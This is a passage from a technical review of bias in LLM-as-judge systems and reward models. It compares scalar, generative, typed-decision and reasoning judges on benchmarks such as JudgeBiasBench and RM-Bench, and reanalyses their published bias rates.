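Zhou and colleagues trained scalar and generative judges from Qwen2.5-7B, with and without extra rejected responses that contained errors and emphasized a biasing feature. The extra data reduced BSR from 33.3% to 14.4% for a scalar judge and from 20.7% to 10.8% for a generative one, narrowing the gap between them from 12.6 percentage points to 3.6.

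Data had a large effect on both judges, but the generative judge did better each time. The two judges differed in more than type. The generative judge was also trained on GPT-4o's reasoning and with reinforcement learning, and its average includes three biases that do not apply to scalar models. The extra responses covered the same kinds of bias as the test, so the experiment shows how well data can reduce biases that developers already know about.

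### How the Skywork-Reward-V2 data were curated

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tried to improve the labels in general instead of correcting a list of known biases. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, they built up about a million pairs over eight rounds, each with the same main steps:

1. A language model describes each pair, including the type of task, how objective the choice is, what a good answer needs and how to label it.
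2. People check some of the pairs and make the final decision. They can use search engines and other models, and must verify facts and code. Their labels are called "gold".
3. A scalar reward model learns from labels that language models have assigned, called "silver", and takes a test on the gold pairs.
4. The system looks for unchecked pairs that resemble the ones the reward model found difficult. It retrieves up to eight for each wrong verdict. For a correct verdict with probability p, it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 0.7 leads to three new pairs.
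5. Several language models label the new pairs after seeing similar gold examples, and their combined verdicts become silver labels.

The second stage needed no further human work. The researchers trained another reward model on gold labels alone, and kept a pair only if its original label agreed with this model and with either the best model from the first stage or the language-model judges. In total, they kept 26 million pairs. The final models have at most 8 billion parameters and use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

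In tests on an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small starting set alone. In a one-round comparison, filtering by language models without human examples raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Annotators who followed the full procedure added 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 for those who saw only the conversation and the two responses.

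The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8, and the prompted judges Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o averaged 70.8 and 70.4. Comparing the Llama version with its predecessor is more informative about bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes the predecessor as a scalar model built on the same Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but trained on 80,000 pairs. The newer model scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, up from 49.3%, and Zhou and colleagues measured a much lower BSR for it.

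This is good evidence that data can greatly reduce a scalar model's dependence on style, but weaker evidence that the type of judge doesn't matter. The prompted judges in the comparison date from 2024, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini still scored 86.2% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, against the scalar model's 80.0%. Many of the training labels also came from language models acting as judges, so the scalar model learned partly from generative judges.

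### What curation leaves behind

Training data curated to remove a bias can produce the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could tell right answers from wrong ones on school mathematics problems when the right answer was either concise or wordy. An older model did better when the right answer was wordy. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove that preference, did worse when the right answer was wordy and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over it.

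Fein and colleagues also tested what happens when the user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the reward model can otherwise get right. The V2 model built on Qwen3-8B sided with the user 23.7% of the time, and the one built on Llama-3.1-8B did so 30.8% of the time. But the Llama version did better on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, scoring 86.5% to the Qwen version's 70.1%. Both had the same curated data and training method, so the differences probably come from the models they started from.

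Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested this more directly by training reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The models then scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about freedom and achievement higher, and the Gemma versions ranked words about love and relationships higher. This difference shrank substantially only after training on about 100,000 preference pairs, and models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point.

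These are differences in values, not in bias toward length or lists. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a bias closer to the surface kind. Reward models ranked text from their own base model higher than other reward models did, even after the researchers separated them by training data. The data also had an effect, since models trained on preferences from the Tulu project favored Tulu's responses more than models trained on Skywork data did.

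### Prompted judges and their own training

Prompted judges are an obvious objection to the data view. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are not scalar reward models, but they also favored long, vague and agreeable answers. Defenders of the data view can reply that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, used human or model preferences for these models too.

There is some support for this reply in the case of sycophancy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this preference can pass into a model. Let A be 1 if a response endorses the user's belief and 0 if not, and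 let r be the learned reward. When training starts to favor high rewards, the share of endorsing responses initially changes in proportion to the covariance of A and r. For a single prompt, this is

Cov(A, r) = q(1 − q) · (average r when A = 1 − average r when A = 0)

where q is the share of endorsing responses before training. If annotators' preferences give agreement a higher average reward, the model will agree more often. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common in their experiments.

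Their analysis explains why an assistant writes agreeable answers. The same assistant plausibly also prefers such answers when it acts as a judge, but they did not test this. Other evidence points to pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) separated the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and random variation on cognitive biases in language models, and found that pretraining was the main cause. Zhou and colleagues also attribute the persistence of length, position and formatting biases to pretraining, although they did not compare judges before and after each stage. Pretraining text is also training data, but cleaning preference pairs does not change it.

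## Scalar and generative judges tested on the same biased pairs

The comparisons so far mostly measured judges' accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about bias. Zhou and colleagues measured bias directly by adding a biasing feature to pairs and testing 11 generative and 7 scalar judges on them. In their published averages, two small scalar models rank ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, and just behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But those averages cover 12 biases for generative judges and only nine for scalar ones, and the ranking changes when both are compared on the same nine.

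### How the pairs were made

The pairs in JudgeBiasBench come from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection in which people chose the better of two responses. Zhou and colleagues drew 500 pairs for each of the 12 biases. Except in the length test, they used only pairs in which the rejected response was at most twice as long as the chosen one, so that length would not distort the other results. They then added the biasing feature in one of four ways:

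- For seven biases, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both responses. It added the feature to the rejected response and weakened or removed it in the chosen one, with instructions to change as little else as possible. The features were greater length, citations, attractive formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user, an emotional tone, and concrete detail such as precise numbers and technical terms.
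- For gender and race, they put a sentence such as "I am a woman" in front of the chosen response.
- For two biases, they changed only the text around the responses. One version states that most people prefer the rejected response. The other puts the chosen response first and follows it with "wait, wait, wait", as if the rejected response were a correction.
- For position, the chosen response came first in the original prompt and second in the altered one.

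The position test detects only a preference for first place. A judge that prefers second place tends to get the original prompt wrong, and BSR excludes verdicts that were already wrong.

A rewrite can change which response is better, so Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the pairs again in the nine tests that altered a response, and kept only the pairs where it still agreed with the human label. This left 3,004 of 4,500 pairs. They give two examples of the same kind of check from the data they made for training judges. In the pair that passed, the user asks for "2 plus 2 but spooky". The chosen response answers 4 in a spooky voice, and the rejected one confidently says the answer is 666. In the pair that failed, the user says "I want to argue with you". Adding attractive formatting had turned the rejected response into a well-organized guide to debating, which was better than the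 chosen response.

Two doctoral students also checked 100 of the rewritten benchmark pairs that had passed the Gemini filter. They found the intended feature in 95 and agreed that the better response was still better in 97. This was least often true for formatting, where the better response stayed better in 14 of 16 pairs. Some of the apparent bias towards formatting may therefore be a fair preference for a response that the rewrite improved.

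Seven of the generative judges were general-purpose models given a judging prompt, and four were fine-tuned to judge. The scalar models were two from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, their predecessor (version 0.2), three from the RewardBench 2 project, and GRM-Llama3-8B, which is unrelated to the generative GRAM judge.

### The bias profiles

The table gives the BSR, in percent, of eight judges. The first four are prompted models, Prometheus 2 is a fine-tuned generative judge with 7 billion parameters, and the last three are scalar models with 8 billion parameters each. A dash marks a test that does not apply to scalar models.

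| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Prometheus 2 | Skywork-V2 (Qwen) | Skywork-V2 (Llama) | Skywork v0.2 (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.2 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 51.2 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 22.2 |
| Citations | 3.1 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 62.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Formatting | 22.1 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 53.2 | 22.2 | 20.4 | 46.8 |
| Confident tone | 5.9 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 10.3 | 68.4 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 21.6 |
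| Sycophancy | 8.1 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 14.8 | 45.4 | 10.5 | 13.7 | 13.6 |
| Emotional tone | 5.5 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 51.4 | 6.5 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| Concrete detail | 1.7 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 68.6 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 18.3 |
| Gender | 10.3 | 13.4 | 8.9 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 15.2 | 23.2 |
| Race | 12.7 | 16.9 | 13.7 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 18.0 | 21.1 | 24.0 |
| Majority opinion | 19.5 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 8.8 | 25.2 | – | – | – |
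| Second thoughts | 11.9 | 8.7 | 11.4 | 8.5 | 15.2 | – | – | – |
| Position | 9.6 | 25.4 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 30.8 | – | – | – |
| **Published average** | 10.2 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 42.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 20.6 |
| **Average of the first nine** | 8.5 | 9.1 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 51.8 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 20.6 |

Most of these figures are based on 200 to 400 originally correct verdicts, so chance could explain a gap of five or six points between two judges on one bias. Some gaps are much larger. Lengthening the wrong answer reversed 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts and 22.5% of DeepSeek-R1's, but only 12.5% and 15.5% for the two Skywork-V2 models. However, o4-mini resisted formatting bias better than both Skywork-V2 models. A developer's choice of judge would therefore depend on whether they are more concerned about rewarding long answers or rewarding headings and bullet points.

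Across the two Llama-based Skywork models, the newer training data lowered the BSR for formatting from 46.8% to 20.4% and the BSR for a confident tone from 21.6% to 6.3%. The BSR for sycophancy stayed at just under 14%, and the BSR for race hardly changed.

The other four scalar models were also weak on formatting, at 35% to 50%. The three from the RewardBench 2 project were strongly affected by the identity sentences, with 33% to 35% for gender and 39% to 55% for race. These three fit Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that scalar judges are particularly vulnerable to gender and race bias, but o4-mini did no better than the Skywork-V2 models on either test. A judge might also mark down an answer to a coding question that opens with "I am a woman" because the sentence is irrelevant. The benchmark has no neutral opening sentence for comparison, so it cannot separate this reaction from prejudice.

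Fine-tuned generative judges did worst. Prometheus 2 changed more than two thirds of its correct verdicts in response to a confident tone or concrete detail, and Auto-J changed about three quarters in response to length or concrete detail. Most of these judges date from 2023 or 2024, so their age may explain the poor results as much as their training does.

### Averaging over the same nine biases

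The published averages weight each test by its number of pairs, n:

average BSR = Σ n · BSR / Σ n

For scalar models the sum covers nine tests with 3,004 pairs. For generative judges it also covers majority opinion, second thoughts and position, with 500 pairs each. On the nine shared tests o4-mini averages 14.1%, and on the other three it averages 8.8%. Its published figure is therefore

(3,004 × 14.1 + 1,500 × 8.8) / 4,504 = 12.3

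The extra tests make o4-mini look better, but they raise Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 8.5% to 10.2% and Kimi K2's from 9.1% to 12.4%, which makes both look worse. Kimi K2 ranks behind the Skywork-V2 models when the extra tests are included, but ahead of them on the nine shared tests. Each of these averages has a margin of error of a little over one point, so the difference between DeepSeek-R1 (12.0%) and the Skywork-V2 models (11.4%) is too small to rank one above the other.

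The recalculation also invalidates one of the paper's examples. To show that an accurate judge may still be biased, Zhou and colleagues cite a scalar model from the RewardBench 2 project. It was more accurate on unaltered pairs than Selene, a fine-tuned generative judge, but had a higher BSR (26.6% against 23.9%). Over the nine shared biases, however, Selene's BSR is 27.6%, higher than the scalar model's. Their general point still holds, because another scalar model was as accurate as the Llama-based Skywork-V2 but had twice its BSR.

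### General-purpose models and reasoning

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general-purpose generative judges are more robust than specialized ones. On the nine shared biases, this clearly holds against fine-tuned generative judges, which range from 27.6% to 51.8%. Against the best scalar models, it holds only for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2, which lead by two to three points. The smaller or older prompted models did much worse, with Qwen3-8B at 20.8%, Qwen2.5-7B at 24.6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 34.5%, so a general-purpose model is not automatically a safe choice.

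They also conclude that reasoning reduces bias, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini did better than non-reasoning judges. But Kimi K2, which answers without a long reasoning trace, beat both DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini on the shared nine. The contrast depends mainly on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-7B, which are also weaker in other ways. The reasoning models had a clear advantage on position bias, with at most 9.6% against Kimi K2's 25.4%.

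One of the paper's training experiments gives more direct evidence. Before reinforcement learning, some versions of Qwen2.5-7B learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, while another learned only the labels. The label-only judge ended with a BSR of 14.3%, and the judges that had imitated reasoning ended at 10.8%, 12.1% and 14.1%, depending on the teacher model. The benefit was therefore between 0.2 and 3.5 points. Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model would be a fairer test than comparing models from different companies.

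### Verdicts that change in both directions

Altering the pairs also corrected many verdicts, which BSR does not count. For the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model, 288 verdicts became wrong and 243 became right. McNemar's test for paired data gives a p-value of 0.056, so the imbalance is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. For version 0.2, 499 became wrong and 230 became right, which is far too uneven to be chance.

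These changes probably happen because rewriting two responses moves their scores slightly in either direction, which changes the winner when the scores were close. Random sampling cannot explain them, because a scalar model's scores barely vary between runs. Much of the newer model's 11.4% may be this kind of instability, with little systematic preference for the added features. The average gap between its scores for the chosen and rejected responses fell by only 7%, from 9.15 to 8.54, compared with 30% for version 0.2.

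Net changes in accuracy show a similar pattern. On the altered pairs, accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points for the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model and by nine points for version 0.2. But the filter may have made the altered pairs easier to judge than the originals, because it removed those on which Gemini disagreed with the human label. That would turn some wrong verdicts into right ones, so the net changes would understate how much the alterations reduced accuracy.

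### Size, data and the Gemini filter

The scalar models all have about 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 have hundreds of billions or more. The judges also differ in age and training data, so the averages do not isolate the effect of writing a verdict.

Some of the judges share a base model, which allows closer comparisons. Qwen3-8B, used as a prompted judge, averaged 20.8% on the nine biases, while the Skywork-V2 scalar model built on it averaged 11.4%. The gap was largest for length (41.2% against 12.5%), while both scored about 22% for formatting. Among the judges built on Llama-3.1-8B, Selene averaged 27.6% and the two Skywork scalar models averaged 20.6% and 11.4%. At this size, the scalar models were less biased in both families. But the Skywork-V2 models were trained on 26 million curated pairs, and Qwen3-8B had no comparable training as a judge.

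In the training experiments described earlier, Zhou and colleagues found a lower BSR for the generative judge. They also trained scalar models with a contrastive loss, which compares the chosen response with several rejected ones. With this loss and training pairs that targeted the known biases, a scalar model built on Llama-3.1-8B had a BSR of 9.3%, compared with 10.8% for their best generative judge, built on Qwen. These results fit the view that good data can matter more than the type of judge.

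The Gemini filter may also favor large generative judges. It removed every pair on which Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the response with the biasing feature, even if the rewrite was sound and the feature had misled Gemini. If large generative judges tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, the remaining test is easier for them than for scalar models. The two annotators checked pairs that had passed the filter, so their check doesn't measure how many sound pairs the filter removed.

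### Typed decision models

A typed decision model (TDM) is a newer kind of judge that combines features of both types. It takes a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. Its prompt contains both responses, as with a pairwise generative judge, but its output is numerical, like a scalar model's. Most TDMs are language models fine-tuned for this purpose. The Perplexity Decider, for example, is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with a decision head in place of its text output.

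*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) compared eight TDMs with seven prompted judges, five of which were models from 2026. It tested nine biases from CALM, a benchmark for prompted judges, and added three tests of its own. It excluded reward models because five of the nine biases involve the order of the responses or references to them by label.

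Each judge received 972 original prompts twice and 13,251 altered prompts once. The repeated prompts made it possible to subtract changes that happen by chance:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repeating the original prompt

Lukassen and colleagues subtract the share of verdicts that change when the original prompt is repeated from the share that change when a cue is added. If a cue changes 15% of a judge's verdicts and repetition changes 9%, the excess is 6 percentage points. They call a result a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 points. The correction matters because, on 439 of the original prompts, six of the TDMs gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when they saw a prompt again, while Qwen3.8-27B did so only 91% of the time. It reduces the number of tests in which the typical TDM looks more robust than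 the typical 2026 prompted judge from eight of eleven to three.

Each of the eight TDMs was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. All of them changed their verdicts when the responses swapped places, and five followed a claim that most people preferred the worse response. None of the 2026 prompted judges had either bias by this standard. However, the two groups differed little on average over all twelve tests. The typical TDM had an excess of 11.5 points, and the typical 2026 prompted judge had an excess of 9.7.

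Two of the TDMs, the Perplexity Decider and Cloudflare's Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, which was also tested as a prompted judge that wrote a short explanation. The table gives the excess in percentage points.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Perplexity Decider | Clef |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority favors the worse response | 6 | 26 | 27 |
| Responses swapped | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Emotional tone in either response | 35 | 29 | 29 |
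| Invented citation in the worse response | 12 | 16 | 17 |
| Invented citation in the better response | 29 | 38 | 34 |
| Padding in the better response | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| **Average of all twelve tests** | 8.6 | 11.2 | 11.8 |

Turning Qwen into a TDM made it much more likely to follow a supposed majority, but less likely to react to padding. The effect on its sensitivity to response order is unclear. Clef and Qwen each changed about 14% of their verdicts when the responses were swapped, and their rates above chance differ only because Qwen changes more verdicts by chance. The comparison cannot show whether the missing explanation caused the stronger majority bias, because the fine-tuning and the form of the request also changed.

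The 2026 prompted judges and the TDMs mostly penalized invented citations, whereas earlier research had found that judges favored them. The typical 2026 prompted judge's accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when Lukassen and colleagues added a citation to the worse response, and fell to 31% when they added it to the better one. Padding the better response also lowered accuracy, from 97% to 85%. JudgeBiasBench adds citations and length only to the rejected response, so a judge that penalizes them will look robust. The low BSR of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Skywork-V2 models for citations could therefore hide a bias against citations. Penalizing invented citations might also be sound judgment, since a reader has good reason to distrust them.

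Lukassen and colleagues also included the neutral comparison that JudgeBiasBench lacks. Some prompts said that one of the assistants belonged to a group such as women or refugees, and the neutral prompts said that it was a software engineer. Mentioning a group changed no more verdicts than mentioning the job did. The study tested no scalar models, but the result supports the suspicion that some judges react to any odd sentence.

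Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better response sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, accuracy fell from 99% to 42% for the typical TDM and from 97% to 30% for the typical 2026 prompted judge. Both responses in this test reach the correct answer and differ mainly in clarity, so an emotional rewrite may have made the better response less clear. The same prompts also tended to change the verdicts of both kinds of judge. In a statistical model of all the changed verdicts, the effects of individual prompts on the two kinds had a correlation of 0.95. Some rewrites may have made the better response worse, but only human ratings of the altered pairs could show whether they did.

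The typical 2026 prompted judge cost 37 times as much as a TDM. A developer could therefore run a TDM in both orders, which removes the position bias, and still pay far less.

### RM-Bench and RewardBench 2

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents each response in three styles and also tests whether a judge notices small errors. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66. The near tie is a judgment error, and the higher score for the longer version suggests a length bias.

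For chat questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct response and then a version with factual errors, and people checked both. For mathematics and code, GPT-4o answered each question several times, and known solutions or tests were used to find a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o then wrote the short and plain-text versions of each response. In 2024, the best of nearly 40 reward models averaged about 70%. A leading model scored 46.6%, worse than guessing, when the wrong response had the richer style.

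*RewardBench 2* is a broader test of ability. It covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus and ties, according to *FastGuide* (2026), a paper on using reward models to steer text generation. The benchmark does not vary style while keeping content fixed, so a high score is weaker evidence against surface bias than a high score on RM-Bench.

*Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) compiles results for several kinds of judge. Some figures come from the original papers and others from new runs, so differences of a few points may reflect the test set-up.

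| Accuracy (%) | Type | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Scalar | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | Scalar | 82.6 | 78.2 |
| RRM-32B | Reasoning | 85.4 | 70.1 |
| RM-R1 (32B) | Reasoning | 83.9 | 71.0 |
| Auto-Rubric (Qwen3-32B) | Rubric | 88.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Prompted | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | Prompted, with evaluation guides and tools | 91.5 | 85.0 |
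| GPT-4o | Prompted | 73.1 | 64.9 |

An 8-billion-parameter scalar model has the highest RM-Bench score in this group, and only Skill-RM beats it on RewardBench 2. The prompted Qwen3.5-27B scores nearly as high on both benchmarks and far higher than GPT-4o, so comparisons with prompted judges from 2024 exaggerate the scalar model's lead. The comparison includes none of the leading closed models of 2026.

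Whether a generative judge beats scalar models can depend on which scalar models it is compared with. In *RightDiff* (November 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues trained a generative judge to list the differences between two responses and separate those that matter from those of style. They report that it surpasses all open reward models. Their version built on Qwen3-8B scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, while the best scalar model in their comparison scored 67.7%. But they did not include the Skywork-V2 series, whose model built on the same Qwen3-8B scores 82.6%. Even the 4-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 model scores 81.6%, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

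Results on RM-Bench and JudgeBiasBench do not always match either. The two Skywork-V2 models in the table are ten points apart on RM-Bench, yet both average 11.4% on the nine shared biases. Part of the gap on RM-Bench is probably because one model is better at spotting errors.

The scalar models' lead also depends on the task. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on long texts, scalar models took most of the top places overall, but generative judges did better on mathematical reasoning, where most scalar models reached only about 70%. The gap is wider when a judge must rank responses by how well they follow detailed instructions. The *Skill-RM* paper measures this with a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement with the correct order and 0 means no relation. The Llama-based Skywork-V2 scored 0.13 and the reasoning judge RRM-32B 0.07, while the prompted Qwen3.5-27B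 scored 0.41 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash 0.51.

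## The case that reasoning before scoring reduces bias

Reasoning before scoring should make first impressions matter less, because a judge that writes a trace can solve the problem, check each response's claims and apply stated criteria before it commits to a verdict. If it answers immediately, it has to weigh correctness against polish in one step, and polish is easier to detect.

Trained judges do learn to work this way. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded judges only for their final verdicts. The judges' reasoning traces came to include evaluation criteria, a reference answer written by the judge, a second check for errors and a comparison of the responses.

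*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for study notes on American history. One response is vague and repetitive and puts the country's founding in 1775. The other is a neat numbered list of dated events. A judge trained only to imitate labeled examples gave both responses 5 out of 10. The reasoning judge identified the wrong date and the repetition and gave scores of 2 and 9, in line with all three human annotators. But the better response's layout may also have helped its score.

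### One model with thinking on and off

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so researchers can compare the two modes of a single model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models judged pairs from the four categories of RewardBench, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers also tried to improve the non-thinking mode with labeled examples, rubrics, reference answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a combination of several verdicts. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy and its compute relative to a plain verdict.

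| Accuracy (%) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Several verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
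| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |

Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at all three model sizes and roughly doubled the computation. Using seven examples took over four times as much computation as thinking and raised accuracy less than half as much. Providing a reference answer achieved about 60% of thinking's gain with less computation, but a much larger model had to write the reference first. Rubrics worked best on safety questions, where the right verdict depends on a policy that the judge may not know.

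Thinking helped more on harder tasks. Both modes of the 4B model were right on 93% of ordinary chat pairs, which left little room for thinking to help. On reasoning pairs, the thinking mode alone was right in 16.6% of cases, and the non-thinking mode alone in 1.7%. But thinking did not make up for a lack of ability, as the 0.6B model scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety in both modes.

Jayarao and colleagues then ran bias tests on the 4B model with 1,000 samples from RewardBench. They swapped the order of the responses, or added a claim that 90% of people preferred one of them. They also labeled an assistant as ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert, gave it a demographic identity, or added an irrelevant story about its volunteer work at an animal shelter. To test for length bias, they had another model pad the worse response. The table shows consistency, the share of verdicts that stayed the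 same. The last column leaves out RewardBench's Reasoning category.

| Consistency (%) | Thinking off | Thinking on | Gain (points) | Gain without Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 83.4 | 91.3 | +7.9 | +3.9 |
| Majority opinion | 86.6 | 91.8 | +5.2 | +3.3 |
| Named author | 91.2 | 93.2 | +2.0 | −0.6 |
| Demographic identity | 87.8 | 93.2 | +5.4 | +3.3 |
| Irrelevant story | 89.2 | 93.8 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
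| Length | 73.9 | 83.5 | +9.6 | +12.4 |

Average consistency rose from 85.3% to 91.1%. Excluding the Reasoning category, where accuracy also rose most, removes more than a third of the gain on every test except length. Wang, Lou and colleagues found that reasoning judges are biased toward phrases that only imitate careful thought, but none of the tests covered this bias.

### Fewer guesses or less bias

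Consistency can rise simply because a judge has become more accurate. Suppose a judge has no surface bias, knows the answer to a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest. If it judges each pair twice, its guesses are right half the time and also agree with each other half the time, so

accuracy = consistency = k + (1 − k)/2

If this judge's accuracy rises from 77% to 96%, its consistency rises by the same amount, from 77% to 96%, even though it had no bias to begin with. Its BSR falls from 15% to 2%, because some of its correct verdicts were lucky guesses that a second run would change.

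The Reasoning category fits this pattern closely. With thinking, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1%, and its consistency after a swap rose from 76.4% to 96.4%. Fewer guesses could explain the whole improvement. Even the large 12.4-point gain on length in Chat Hard is smaller than the 18.7-point rise in accuracy there.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* also found that more accurate judges tended to change fewer verdicts when the two responses were swapped. Across eight judges on LLMBar, which tests whether judges can recognize which response follows an instruction, the correlation between accuracy and the share of verdicts changed was −0.957.

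Guessing less often still helps, because surface features probably influence a judge most when it is unsure. This is a good reason to use a reasoning judge, but it also implies that an equally accurate judge that doesn't reason first would resist those features just as well.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closer to separating bias from accuracy. They trained a judge with GRPO, with and without a reward for keeping its reasoning in the required format. Without this reward, the judge tended to skip the reasoning and go straight to a verdict. The two versions were almost equally accurate on unaltered pairs, at 71.7% and 72.1%, but BSR was 13.6% without the reward and 10.8% with it. However, the version trained with the reward did slightly worse on RM-Bench.

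*RM-R1* reports nearly the same average accuracy on RM-Bench for a 7B reasoning judge (70.2%) and an early 8B Skywork scalar model (70.1%). The scalar model's accuracy fell from 89.0% when the correct response had the richer style to 46.6% on the hardest pairs, where the wrong response did. The reasoning judge's accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 59.7%. For another 7B version, built on a model already trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, it fell from 75.9% to 68.1%. These judges were less sensitive to style without being much more accurate overall. But their base models and training data differed from the scalar model's, and better data later greatly improved a Skywork scalar model of the same size on the hardest pairs.

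### Judges trained to reason

Prompting a model to explain itself has had mixed effects. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared pairwise verdicts with and without a written explanation, and found that omitting the explanation reduced the most extreme effects of order. But when the judge had to rank a whole list, intermediate reasoning reduced the effect of order. Several groups have therefore trained judges to reason well instead of relying on a prompt.

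Chen, Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train judges that reason and then give each response a score from 1 to 10. The reward has four parts:

- 1 point for the correct format, with penalties for errors;
- 2 points for ranking the responses correctly, or −1.5 for getting the ranking wrong;
- up to 1 point for scores close to the labeled ones;
- 0.2 points if the ranking is correct and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the labels.

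On a test with human labels, the 7B reasoning judge had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 75.1, compared with 68.0 for the same base model trained to imitate labeled judgments. The reasoning judge's lead was largest in the categories where the most pairs needed reasoning. But F1 fell to 71.3 with a small bonus for longer traces, so length alone did not improve the reasoning.

When the two responses swapped positions, the base model gave the same verdict 77.1% of the time, and the trained judge did so 84.5% of the time. The share of pairs in which the judge favored the first position fell from 13.0% to 5.4%, while the share in which it favored the second barely changed, from 9.9% to 10.1%. Random guessing would favor both positions equally, so the difference between these shares is a better sign of bias than how often the verdict changed. The trained judge changed its verdict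 less often, but this difference grew from 3.0 points toward the first position to 4.7 points toward the second.

*J4R* (Xu, Zhou et al., 2025) argues that judges trained with reinforcement learning alone still often change their verdicts on difficult problems when the two responses are swapped. Its version of GRPO samples 16 judgments of a pair in each order. It compares each judgment's reward with the average for all 32 and with the average for its own order, so that the judge learns to treat both orders as the same problem. On JudgeBench, ordinary GRPO raised the share of pairs judged consistently from 68.9% to 73.4%, and the new version raised it to 81.1%.

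More than a third of that extra consistency came from the judge getting more pairs wrong in both orders. That share rose from 19.7% to 24.3%, while the share it got right in both orders rose from 49.1% to 56.9%.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained a pairwise judge by rewarding it only when it was right in both orders of the two responses. With this training, the share of an 8B Llama model's JudgeBench verdicts that changed when the responses were swapped fell from 37.4% to 26.0%. They also trained a pointwise reasoning judge, which scores each response separately and so cannot have position bias, but can give both the same score. It tied on 8.0% of pairs, compared with 26.9% for the untrained Llama model scoring responses separately. Separate scoring without training therefore produced ties about as often as the trained pairwise judge changed its verdict.

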